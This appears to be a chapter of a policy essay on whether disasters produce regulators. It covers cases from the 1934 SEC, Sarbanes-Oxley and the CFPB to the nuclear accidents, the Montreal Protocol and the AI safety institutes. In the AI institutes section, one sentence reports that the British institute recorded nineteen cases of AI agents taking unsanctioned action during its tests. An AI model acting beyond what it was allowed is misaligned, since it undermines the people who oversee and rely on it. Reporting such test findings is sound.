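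In May 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Securities Act, which required companies to disclose information when they sold new securities. The Federal Trade Commission enforced it. The exchanges fought harder against the 1934 bill, which dealt with trading in existing shares. Its first version also relied on the Federal Trade Commission, but Wall Street preferred a new agency. Congress eventually agreed and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which began work in July 1934. The SEC could register exchanges, require listed companies to publish regular accounts, and act against market manipulation.

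For three years after the crash, Hoover could treat it as a misfortune, because a fall in share prices does not prove that anyone did wrong. Pecora then publicly identified bankers and specific abuses. However, his hearings became famous in the same few months that Roosevelt took office with large majorities in Congress, so it is hard to tell how much the hearings achieved by themselves. The crash probably made a law possible, but passing one also took an election and an inquiry.

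### Enron, WorldCom and the audit board

American accountants largely regulated themselves until 2002. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after misleading investors about its debts and profits. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from checking its accounts.

The House passed a bill in April 2002 that left much of the design of a new audit regulator to the SEC. Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted Congress itself to create a stronger board. Accounting firms lobbied against his bill, and he postponed the committee's vote in May because he lacked support. The committee approved it by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June. A week later the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had disguised $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July, and President George W.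 Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

The bill had stalled in the spring but was moving again before WorldCom's announcement. It might have passed the Senate anyway, but negotiations with the House would probably have left it much weaker. The Farmington explosion probably had a similar effect on coal mining law. Michael (2006), in *Self-Regulation for Safety and Security*, finds the speed and near-unanimity of the response remarkable at a time when most politicians wanted a smaller federal government.

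According to the SEC (2026), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. The board has binding powers, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, so a hostile SEC can weaken it without a new law from Congress.

### A consumer bureau proposed before the crisis peaked

In the summer of 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, published an article called "Unsafe at Any Rate" in the journal *Democracy*. She observed that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of bursting into flames, but that a family could get a mortgage with a one-in-five chance of ending in foreclosure. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, similar to the agency that regulates toasters.

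Mortgage lenders were already failing and families were losing their homes when Warren's article appeared, so the CFPB does not count as an anticipatory body. But she proposed it more than a year before the events that people usually credit with creating it, such as the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill for the regulator in the autumn of 2008, the Obama administration proposed its own version in June 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act created the bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later.

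KIOS's *1 year into Trump's second term, a consumer watchdog agency* (2026) explains that the bureau took over consumer protection work from several agencies and gained new powers to supervise companies and write rules. It can sue lenders for unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, but the Act does not let it cap interest rates. By its own count, it had returned $19.7 billion to consumers by January 2025. Congress funded it through the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so that later Congresses could not defund it by refusing an annual budget.

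Critics had long accused the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau of overreaching and harming small lenders. The second Trump administration tried to close it. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the acting director, told staff to stop work, and in April about 1,400 employees received layoff notices that would have left about 200. In July Congress cut the bureau's budget nearly in half. The administration then argued that the bureau could not draw money from the Federal Reserve while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. A judge rejected that argument in December. MortgagePoint's *CFPB Plans Return-to-Office Recall as Legal and Funding Battles Intensify* (2026) reports that a second judge ordered the bureau in March 2026 to keep requesting money, and that the administration appealed.

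Courts have also delayed the layoffs. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an appeals court upheld an injunction against firing nearly two-thirds of the staff. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes the outcome as less conclusive, with a trial judge left to review the administration's latest plan first.

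GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published in December 2026, reports that the bureau closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It has started one new case since changing its priorities, whereas it previously started between 8 and 56 a year. Almost 40 per cent of the staff left between January 2025 and July 2026, and the latest plan would leave about 570 people, roughly a third of the original number. The bureau says the changes reduce the burden on business and respect the legal limits on its authority. It did not answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision.

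### Two centuries of scandals and laws

*Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) tests whether scandals generally come before regulation, using data from 26 countries between 1800 and 2015, with shorter records for some. Hail, Tahoun and Wang searched each country's leading newspapers for scandals, read histories and consulted local experts. They took most of the regulations from legal records and earlier scholarship. Their scandals included practices that were legal but that the public condemned as morally wrong, such as much of Enron's accounting.

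The study found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 regulations. Across all the countries, there were about 4 scandals and 2 regulations a year before 1970, and about 33 and 15 afterwards. Because both rose together, the totals cannot show which came first. In Italy, for example, scandals peaked in 1993 and two new rules followed in 1995, but other new rules had arrived between 1990 and 1992, before the peak.

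To separate the two, they used a Granger test, which asks whether the past of one series helps to forecast another after taking account of the second series' own past. In simplified form, they estimated:

chance of a new regulation this year = a + b × (recent scandals) + c × (recent regulations)

"Recent" means the average over the previous three years. If b is positive, knowing about past scandals improves the forecast of regulation. A second equation forecast scandals in the same way. The equations also controlled for national income, inflation and lasting differences between countries.

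Scandals in each of the previous three years raised the chance of a new regulation by about 6 percentage points, when countries introduced at least one regulation in about 21 per cent of all years. New regulations in each of the previous three years raised the chance of a scandal by about 12 points. The results varied considerably between periods and countries:

| Sample | Did scandals predict regulation? | Did regulation predict scandals? |
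|---|---|---|
| All countries and years | Yes | Yes |
| 1800 to 1945 | No | Yes |
| 1946 to 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| 1970 to 2015 only | No | No |
| Developed markets | No | Yes |
| Emerging markets | Yes | Yes |
| Accounting scandals and rules only | Only in the simplest model | Yes |

"No" in the table means that the relationship was not statistically significant, so it could still exist. After 1970, Britain had only six years without a scandal and Japan only eight, so the tests had few scandal-free years to use for comparison. Still, the evidence that scandals lead to regulation is weakest for rich countries in recent decades, the setting in which the American audit board was created. A review in Prospect of work by the political scientists Culpepper and Lee suggests that a scandal can fail to change policy where public opinion is already polarised, because new evidence persuades few people.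 It gives the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example.

Even a positive result shows only that one thing tends to come before another. A third factor could produce both, such as a growing stock market, which creates more opportunities for fraud and more investors who want protection. Hail and colleagues controlled for financial crises, which changed the results little, but they could not control for everything. They also dated each regulation from its enactment, so a bill drafted before a scandal but passed after it counts as following the scandal. Annual data can also hide a real effect. WorldCom's admission and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act both came in 2002, so the test could not count one as a predictor of the other.

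The finding that regulation predicts scandals has several possible explanations. Firms may move their misconduct to areas that the new rules do not cover, or governments may fail to enforce the rules. New rules may also turn accepted behaviour into an offence. American companies could treat bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business until Congress outlawed such bribes in 1977. The SEC brought more than 50 cases over the next twenty years. A rise in scandals after that law is partly a sign that the law worked. The study therefore cannot determine whether regulation fails, although it concludes without qualification that regulations "do not curb corporate misconduct".

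Newspapers are also an incomplete record of fraud because they report only the frauds that somebody has noticed. The SEC and the press both ignored repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud until the 2008 crisis forced him to sell his funds' assets. Early newspapers were shorter and are harder to search, which may explain part of the increase in reported scandals since 1970. Reporters may look harder for fraud when a new law has made it a political subject, which would make regulation seem to cause scandals.

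Selection could exaggerate the opposite effect. A pure accounting scandal entered the data only if it received prominent coverage and later attention from scholars, and historians are more likely to write about a scandal that led to a law. Suppose 100 frauds occur and laws follow 20 of them by coincidence. If historians write about all 20 but only half of the other 80, the data will contain 60 frauds, and laws will seem to follow a third of frauds instead of a fifth. Checks with local experts would reduce this bias but probably not remove it.

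### Romano and Coffee on crisis laws

The legal scholar Roberta Romano thinks crises produce bad laws. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she argued that Congress, rushing to respond to Enron and WorldCom, adopted proposals that had circulated for years without good evidence that they worked. For example, the Act restricted the consulting that auditors could do for their clients, but most of the studies she reviewed found no link between such consulting and worse audits. She later argued that laws passed in a financial crisis should expire after several years unless Congress renews them.

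The cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act supports part of Romano's case. Section 404 requires companies to assess their internal financial controls. The SEC expected this to cost the average company about $91,000 a year, but in a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, large companies reported average first-year costs above $4 million. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the most expensive part. Her charge of haste applies less well to the CFPB, since Congress had three years to consider Warren's idea.

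John Coffee, another legal scholar, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that Congress seldom passes serious financial reform except after a crisis. Investors are numerous and mostly busy with other things, which puts them at a disadvantage against banks and accounting firms, which are few, rich and attentive. A crisis briefly overcomes this disadvantage, but once public attention fades, the industry gets the rules softened, delayed or left unenforced. Coffee therefore thought that an expiry date would give the industry an easy way to end a reform law.

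Michael defends quick action on different grounds. Visible government intervention calms people in a crisis, even before anyone knows whether it will work, but the reassurance soon fades unless results follow. This is a stronger reason for acting quickly than for making every hasty rule permanent.

Contrary to Coffee's prediction, the Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* argues that emergency measures tend to become entrenched and permanently enlarge the government. The CFPB partly fits both accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act is still in force and opponents have failed to abolish the bureau, but the bureau has almost stopped bringing cases. A hostile administration caused this as much as the slow lobbying that Coffee described.

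The audit board's decline has been milder. The SEC (2026) cut the board's budget for the year by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, and presented this as fiscal discipline. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board proposed to drop some quality-control standards adopted in 2024. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board planned to close its investor advocate's office. The SEC is also hiring its own team to pursue auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) speculates that this team may take over the board's enforcement work, in which case the board would lose influence but auditors might not face weaker enforcement.

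The expiry dates Romano proposed would have given reformers an earlier chance to reduce the costs of Section 404, but they would probably have ended the CFPB. If the Dodd-Frank Act had expired after five years, Congress would have had to renew it in 2015, when Republicans controlled both chambers. President Obama's veto, which could block a repeal, would not have kept the act in force if Congress had refused to renew it.

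## Which disasters produce regulators, and how large the response is

Eight of the thirteen laws, rules and treaties in the table had already been drafted before the disaster that people credit for their adoption. In four of those eight, the disaster changed an important part of the text.

| Origin of the text | Measure | Disaster | What the disaster changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted, little changed | Steamboat Act, 1838 | Moselle explosion | The House acted after the Senate had passed a bill |
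| Drafted, little changed | Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Two mid-air collisions in 1958 | Congress acted months ahead of schedule |
| Drafted, little changed | Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, 1969 | Farmington explosion | Coal operators found the bill harder to weaken |
| Drafted, little changed | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | WorldCom fraud | The stronger Senate version prevailed |
| Drafted, then altered | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Added review of new drugs before sale |
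| Drafted, then altered | Drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide | Tightened control of human trials |
| Drafted, then altered | British lifeboat rules, 1912 | Titanic | Required places for everyone aboard |
| Drafted, then altered | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Exxon Valdez | Added double hulls |
| Written afterwards | Biologics Control Act, 1902 | Contaminated antitoxin and vaccine | Prompted the proposal and the votes |
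| Written afterwards | New York factory laws, from 1911 | Triangle fire | Led to the inquiry that wrote the bills |
| Written afterwards | Securities Exchange Act, 1934 | 1929 crash | Revived an old idea that had failed in 1914 |
| Written afterwards | Right-to-Know Act, 1986 | Bhopal | Spread nationally what some states already required |
| Written afterwards | Two nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl | Turned voluntary guidelines into treaties |

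Some of these classifications depend on which event counts as the disaster. The Senate's audit bill came before WorldCom's admission, but Congress wrote it because of Enron. If Enron counts as the disaster, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would belong with the laws written afterwards.

### Did the disaster cause the law?

Timing alone is weak evidence that a disaster caused a law to pass. Oil spill bills failed in all seven Congresses from 1975 to 1988, and one passed in the next Congress, after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. But if the law had been equally likely to pass in any of those eight Congresses, it would still have had a one in eight chance of passing in that one.

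Changes to a bill's text are better evidence of a disaster's influence, because a new clause aimed at the failure that has just occurred is unlikely to be a coincidence. Nobody in Congress was pressing for double hulls in 1988, the year before the Exxon Valdez spill, and Senator Copeland's main drug bills did not require review before sale until Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people in 1937.

Bills failed for years before passing, so a draft alone was not enough and something else had to change. Copeland's drug bill took five years to pass, and the first steamboat Act came fourteen years after the first steamboat bill. For the 1962 drug amendments, the change was probably the thalidomide disaster. The 1958 collisions had much less effect, because the administration already planned to ask for an aviation agency the following January.

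When a disaster struck and nobody had already drafted a law, the result was often an inquiry, compensation or a weak law. Texas City and Hawks Nest led mainly to payments for victims. The Right-to-Know Act made factories report their chemicals but did not limit those chemicals. The New York factory laws are the main exception, but the leaders of the commission that drafted them also controlled the legislature, which was an unusual advantage. Having a draft did not guarantee a strong law either. In 1838 Congress had Bache's detailed bill and passed a much weaker one.

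The table leaves out disasters that led to no law, and the largest comparative study of the subject has the same limitation. *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book edited by Balleisen and three colleagues at Duke University, covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose crises that were typically followed by change, because they wanted to know how rules change rather than whether they do. They suggest that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. They also cite the acid rain programme that Congress created in 1990 as an example of regulation without a crisis.

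### Three nuclear accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did the least harm of the three best-known nuclear accidents, but it did not have the least effect on regulation. On 28 March 1979 a pump failure shut down one of the plant's reactors, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. Control-room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, and the operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

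The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the accident exposed the two million people nearby to an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and that investigators found no detectable health effects. The NRC nevertheless revised its requirements for equipment, operator training, control-room instruments and emergency planning. It also expanded an inspection programme begun in 1977 so that at least two inspectors worked full-time at each plant. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* describes the accident as the greatest single influence on nuclear regulation in history.

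The companies also created their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Four industry groups announced the plan on 28 June 1979, three months after the accident. The presidential commission investigating the accident did not recommend that the industry develop its own standards until October (NEI, *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*). Mattson (1979) reported in a memo to the commissioners, *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, that the organisers wanted about 200 staff to evaluate plants and accredit training courses, but still had to convince 250 utility chief executives. The organisers were also exploring mutual insurance against the extraordinary costs of a future accident, and expected to offer it only to companies that joined the institute.

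INPO has no legal powers, but the insurance plan would have given companies a financial reason to submit to inspection. Utilities also had a reason to police one another, because an accident at one company's plant had frightened the public about every company's plants. Drug makers and shipowners mostly lacked that reason.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was far worse. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries about an accident and one on helping countries respond.

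They could move so quickly because the IAEA already had the experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident. The conventions require a government to report an accident that could send radiation across a border, but they don't let anyone inspect or close another country's reactor. Governments give up very little by promising to warn their neighbours, which may explain the speed as much as the severity of the accident does.

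The Fukushima accident of March 2011, caused by an earthquake and tsunami, received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. It forced about 100,000 people from their homes, though radiation caused few if any of the early deaths. The IAEA's members responded that September with a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed a treaty amendment to bring older reactors closer to the safety standards for new ones. Other countries, including the United States, opposed it, and in 2015 the treaty's parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

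The response was much larger inside Japan. The old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and in 2012 the government replaced it with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. Fukushima produced no treaty, however. Governments had closed the obvious international gap, the lack of any duty to warn, 25 years before the accident. The remaining problem was the safety of individual reactors, which is expensive to improve and over which governments guard their control.

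Oil spills show the same weak connection between harm and response. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. The Interior Department broke up its offshore regulator, but Congress passed nothing comparable to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The House approved a bill in July 2010 that the Senate never voted on. Balleisen listed the disaster in 2014, with a question mark, as a possible case of limited or cosmetic change. The 1990 Act had already dealt with liability, which reduced the need for a new law, but an official commission still found the rules and inspections for drilling inadequate.

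### COVID-19 and dangerous pathogen research

COVID-19 has killed at least 7 million people by official counts, and probably far more, but new controls on research with dangerous pathogens have been modest. Stricter control would be the obvious remedy if the virus escaped from a laboratory, as some investigators suspect. Even people who believe it came from animals have reason to worry about gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily.

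The main international result was an agreement on preparing for outbreaks, the Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak began. They postponed the hardest question, how countries should share pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, to an annex, and no country could sign the agreement until they had settled it. The agreement explicitly gives the WHO no authority to order lockdowns or travel bans, and it does not create a laboratory inspectorate.

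Since 2017, US federal officials had reviewed some high-risk experiments before funding them. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The policy and the order work mainly through conditions on federal grants, so privately funded laboratories can largely avoid them. The order called for a plan to cover such laboratories but did not create a body that could license or forbid their work. Senator Rand Paul introduced a bill in 2024 to create an independent board with power to block federal funding, and reintroduced it in 2025 after it lapsed.

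The dispute over the virus's origin probably explains much of this. After Three Mile Island, engineers could identify the faulty valve, the misleading instruments and the mistakes in training, and each finding suggested a rule. Nobody has proved that a laboratory caused the pandemic, and the Chinese government has withheld information that might help settle the question. Many virologists also opposed tighter limits, arguing that such limits would obstruct work on vaccines and surveillance.

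### Deaths, news and blame

The number of deaths affects how governments respond, but less than one might expect. Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 per cent of them. A disaster with ten times as many deaths was only about ten percentage points more likely to receive relief.

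They mainly wanted to know whether television news changed the government's decisions. A simple comparison would not answer this, because severe disasters attract both reporters and relief. They therefore needed something that affected news coverage but had nothing to do with how badly a disaster's victims needed help, and they used two measures of competing news. One was whether the Olympic Games were on. The other, "news pressure", was the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. In simplified form, they estimated:

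news coverage = b₁ × (news pressure) + b₂ × (Olympics) + controls

relief = a × (news coverage) + controls

The controls included country, disaster type, month and year, and some versions added the numbers killed and affected. The second equation uses only the variation in coverage that competing news explains, so *a* estimates the effect of coverage itself.

When the top three news items took 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster's chance of appearing in the news fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. Dividing 3 by 4 suggests that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 points, close to the study's full estimate of around 70. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25 points, and applies only to borderline disasters that make the news only on a quiet day. The average effect over all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points, according to the study. A disaster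 during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

The study is persuasive about relief, because the dates of the Olympics have no plausible connection to the severity of a foreign flood. It is less informative about regulators, because an ambassador could approve relief within days, but a law needs a majority and often takes more than a year. By then the competing story will have left the news. The Sultana explosion fits the theory, but the law had no obvious gap that more coverage could have exposed.

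Coverage also depends on the kind of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that for every person killed by a volcano, nearly 39,000 must die in a food shortage for it to have the same chance of appearing on American television. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources and found that foreign coverage is greater for earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than for floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, although it also rises strongly with deaths. This may help explain why the Triangle fire led to a labour code and the slower disaster at Hawks Nest did not.

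*Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, describes possible responses to a crisis that range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to reorganising institutions and tightening standards. In 2014, Balleisen listed factors that make change significant, including earlier investment in blocked reforms, the severity of the harm, clear villains and victims, a persuasive account of what went wrong, and a series of similar events. Another factor is whether people think the same thing could happen to them, which depends on shared technology as well as distance. After Chernobyl, Western officials could tell voters that the reactor was a Soviet design, but American utilities could not point to a similar difference after Three Mile Island.

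Victims explain less than popular histories suggest. Thalidomide's harm to children helped to pass a law, but Three Mile Island transformed an industry without any identifiable victims. A sense that officials should have known better can also create pressure for reform. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, finds that this "policy regret" tends to accompany a push for major reform. Such regret is not sufficient, however. Investigators found that engineers had designed New Orleans's levees for standard hurricanes rather than the most severe ones, yet Katrina is among the crises that may have changed little.

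An existing institution helps most when the remedy falls within its powers. The NRC could rewrite its own rules in 1979, but the IAEA had no authority over reactor designs in 2011, and the WHO cannot inspect a laboratory without the host government's consent. A remedy beyond the institution's powers needs a law or a treaty, and the outcome then depends on how strong the opponents are. Romano's *The Crisis Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* finds that major American banking laws passed after crises came with more media attention than other major banking laws. They also tended to come from more liberal Congresses, with House majorities better able to act alone. Some of those majorities may have resulted from the crisis, as Roosevelt's did after the 1929 crash, so the effects of media attention and political strength are hard to separate.

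### Disasters too rare to provide reminders

Public attention to a danger fades after a disaster, and only common accidents happen often enough to renew it. As an invented example, suppose people take a danger seriously for ten years after it causes a disaster. If such a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, there is about a 40 per cent chance that one has happened in the past ten years. If the annual chance is 0.1 per cent, that figure falls to about 1 per cent. Supporters of a regulator for the rarer danger would almost never find the public receptive, even if that disaster would kill a thousand times as many people.

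Wiener attributes the neglect of very rare catastrophes to three causes. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and there is none to recall. Their concern also does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, which he calls "mass numbing". The threat of punishment deters too little, since nobody could pay for the worst catastrophes and there might be no court left to hear the case.

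The table provides no direct test of his argument because it includes only disasters that happened. COVID-19 does show that even a vivid example may not be enough when people disagree about its cause. But an accident short of a catastrophe can also serve as the reminder. Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet it convinced utilities and regulators that a commercial reactor's core could melt, and they changed how they ran their plants before a meltdown at an American commercial plant had killed anyone.

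## Sputnik, the ozone hole and ChatGPT

The launch of Sputnik, the discovery of the ozone hole and the release of ChatGPT all alarmed governments before anyone could identify a victim. New institutions followed each event, so mass casualties are not necessary for creating them. Only some of these institutions have the power to compel companies to act.

### Sputnik and two agencies for building

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It was an 84-kilogram metal sphere that did little except transmit beeps. Americans worried more about the rocket, because if it could lift a satellite into orbit, it could probably carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The United States first tried to launch its own satellite that December, but the rocket rose about a metre and exploded in front of television cameras.

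The Defense Department acted first, setting up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) by internal directive on 7 February 1958. Congress confirmed the department's authority to do so that month. ARPA took charge of space and missile-defence projects that the armed services had been competing over. It had no laboratories of its own and paid companies, universities and the services to do the work.

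NASA took longer because it needed a statute. Rockefeller's committee on government organisation, which had started the aviation study three years earlier, advised Eisenhower in March 1958 to build a civilian space agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. That research body, founded in 1915, employed about 8,000 people and already worked on rocket-powered aircraft. Eisenhower sent Congress a bill in April and signed it on 29 July. NASA opened on 1 October, three days before the first anniversary of Sputnik's launch. It could open only two months after the signing because most of its staff transferred from the Advisory Committee and stayed in the same workplaces.

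Neither agency could license, inspect or fine anyone. Americans feared they had fallen behind, and the obvious remedy was to build more rockets. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 later limited what governments could do in space, and Congress did not create a licensing system for private launches until 1984. ARPA was arguably an anticipatory body, since its founders wanted to prevent another surprise, but it never had or needed binding powers over industry. Both agencies still exist, ARPA under the name DARPA.

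### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃) and then with loose oxygen atoms (O):

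Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle thousands of times, so a small amount of CFC could do a lot of damage. The gases also last for decades, so the damage would continue long after companies stopped selling them. By the time doctors could measure the harm, it would be too late to prevent much of it.

The Option Space is only partly right that the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for the next ten years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. But other uses kept growing, and manufacturers held off further limits.

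The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) coordinated research from 1977 and convened treaty talks from 1982. By March 1985 governments could agree only on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to sharing information but set no limit on CFCs. The United States and its allies wanted everyone to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had largely done already. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which was far above what its factories were producing. The negotiators agreed to keep talking and aimed to adopt a protocol in 1987 that would limit CFCs.

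Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. The forum, the framework convention and the target date for the treaty that followed were all in place before this report, though popular accounts often treat the "ozone hole" as the treaty's cause. Scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks. The news very likely made ministers more willing to accept cuts, but it probably affected the treaty's strictness more than its timing.

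The Protocol froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level and required cuts of 20 per cent by 1993 and 50 per cent by 1998. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Its most unusual provision lets the members deepen the cuts by a two-thirds vote that also binds those who voted against. In 1990 they decided to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. According to The Option Space, the world has eliminated 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

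Substitutes for CFCs were less ready than the forum was. The chemical company DuPont had cut back its research around 1980, and in 1986 it said that substitutes would take about five years if regulation created a market for them, contrary to The Option Space, which credits it with developing profitable alternatives before the treaty. Other propellants could replace CFCs in spray cans, but a good replacement for the gas in refrigerators reached the market only after governments had agreed to the cuts. The fund to help poorer countries switch dates from 1990, after the treaty, though The Option Space also counts it among the treaty's prepared tools.

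The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation but supported a strong treaty. The Option Space gives much of the credit to George Shultz, the secretary of state, who found the scientific evidence convincing. The administration's economists also calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the cuts would cost. Not everyone in the cabinet agreed, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead.

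The Montreal Protocol counts as anticipatory under the definition used here, although the case is not clear-cut. Nobody could yet attribute an illness to ozone loss, but scientists had already measured damage to the layer. By 1987 governments were therefore responding to more than a theory, even if they did not agree on what had caused the hole. The Protocol also has no inspectors. Countries report their own figures and control their own companies through existing agencies such as the EPA. Even so, it imposed binding and costly limits on an industry when nobody could identify a single victim, which none of the American safety laws in the earlier cases did.

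### The British and American AI institutes

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the chatbot had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Although nothing had gone wrong, the program's abilities alarmed people, and thousands of researchers and others signed open letters about where the technology might lead.

In April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The taskforce was meant partly to help Britain build its own models, but it soon concentrated on safety. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the science ministry. No act of Parliament established it, and it tests companies'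 models with their agreement.

The institute can find and publish problems. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026 it reported nineteen cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, took unsanctioned action during its tests. But it had no authority to order a developer to fix anything.

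The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Commerce Department housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institute survived, but that June the administration dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

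It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, after one left within days of being hired and the next resigned within months. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will let politicians soften the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

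A House committee voted in June 2026 for a bill that would establish the center in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can reorganise or close the center much more easily than a president could close NASA.

### China's interim measures

China had binding rules in force before either institute opened. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules in April 2023, and its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August, backed by six other departments. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain that a service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must register and pass a security assessment before release. Its provider has to show, among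 other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individuals' rights.

The regulator could move quickly because it already had related rules and laws to build on. It had required companies to register recommendation algorithms since 2022 and had finished rules on deepfakes days before ChatGPT appeared. The measures are based on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, so no legislature had to debate them. Companies still won some changes. The draft would have made them guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version calls for effective steps to improve it.

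These are real powers over market entry, comparable in form to the FDA's. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. A 2025 national standard lists 31 categories of risk for developers to test, including discrimination and unreliable service. Official guidance now covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. The measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

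### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

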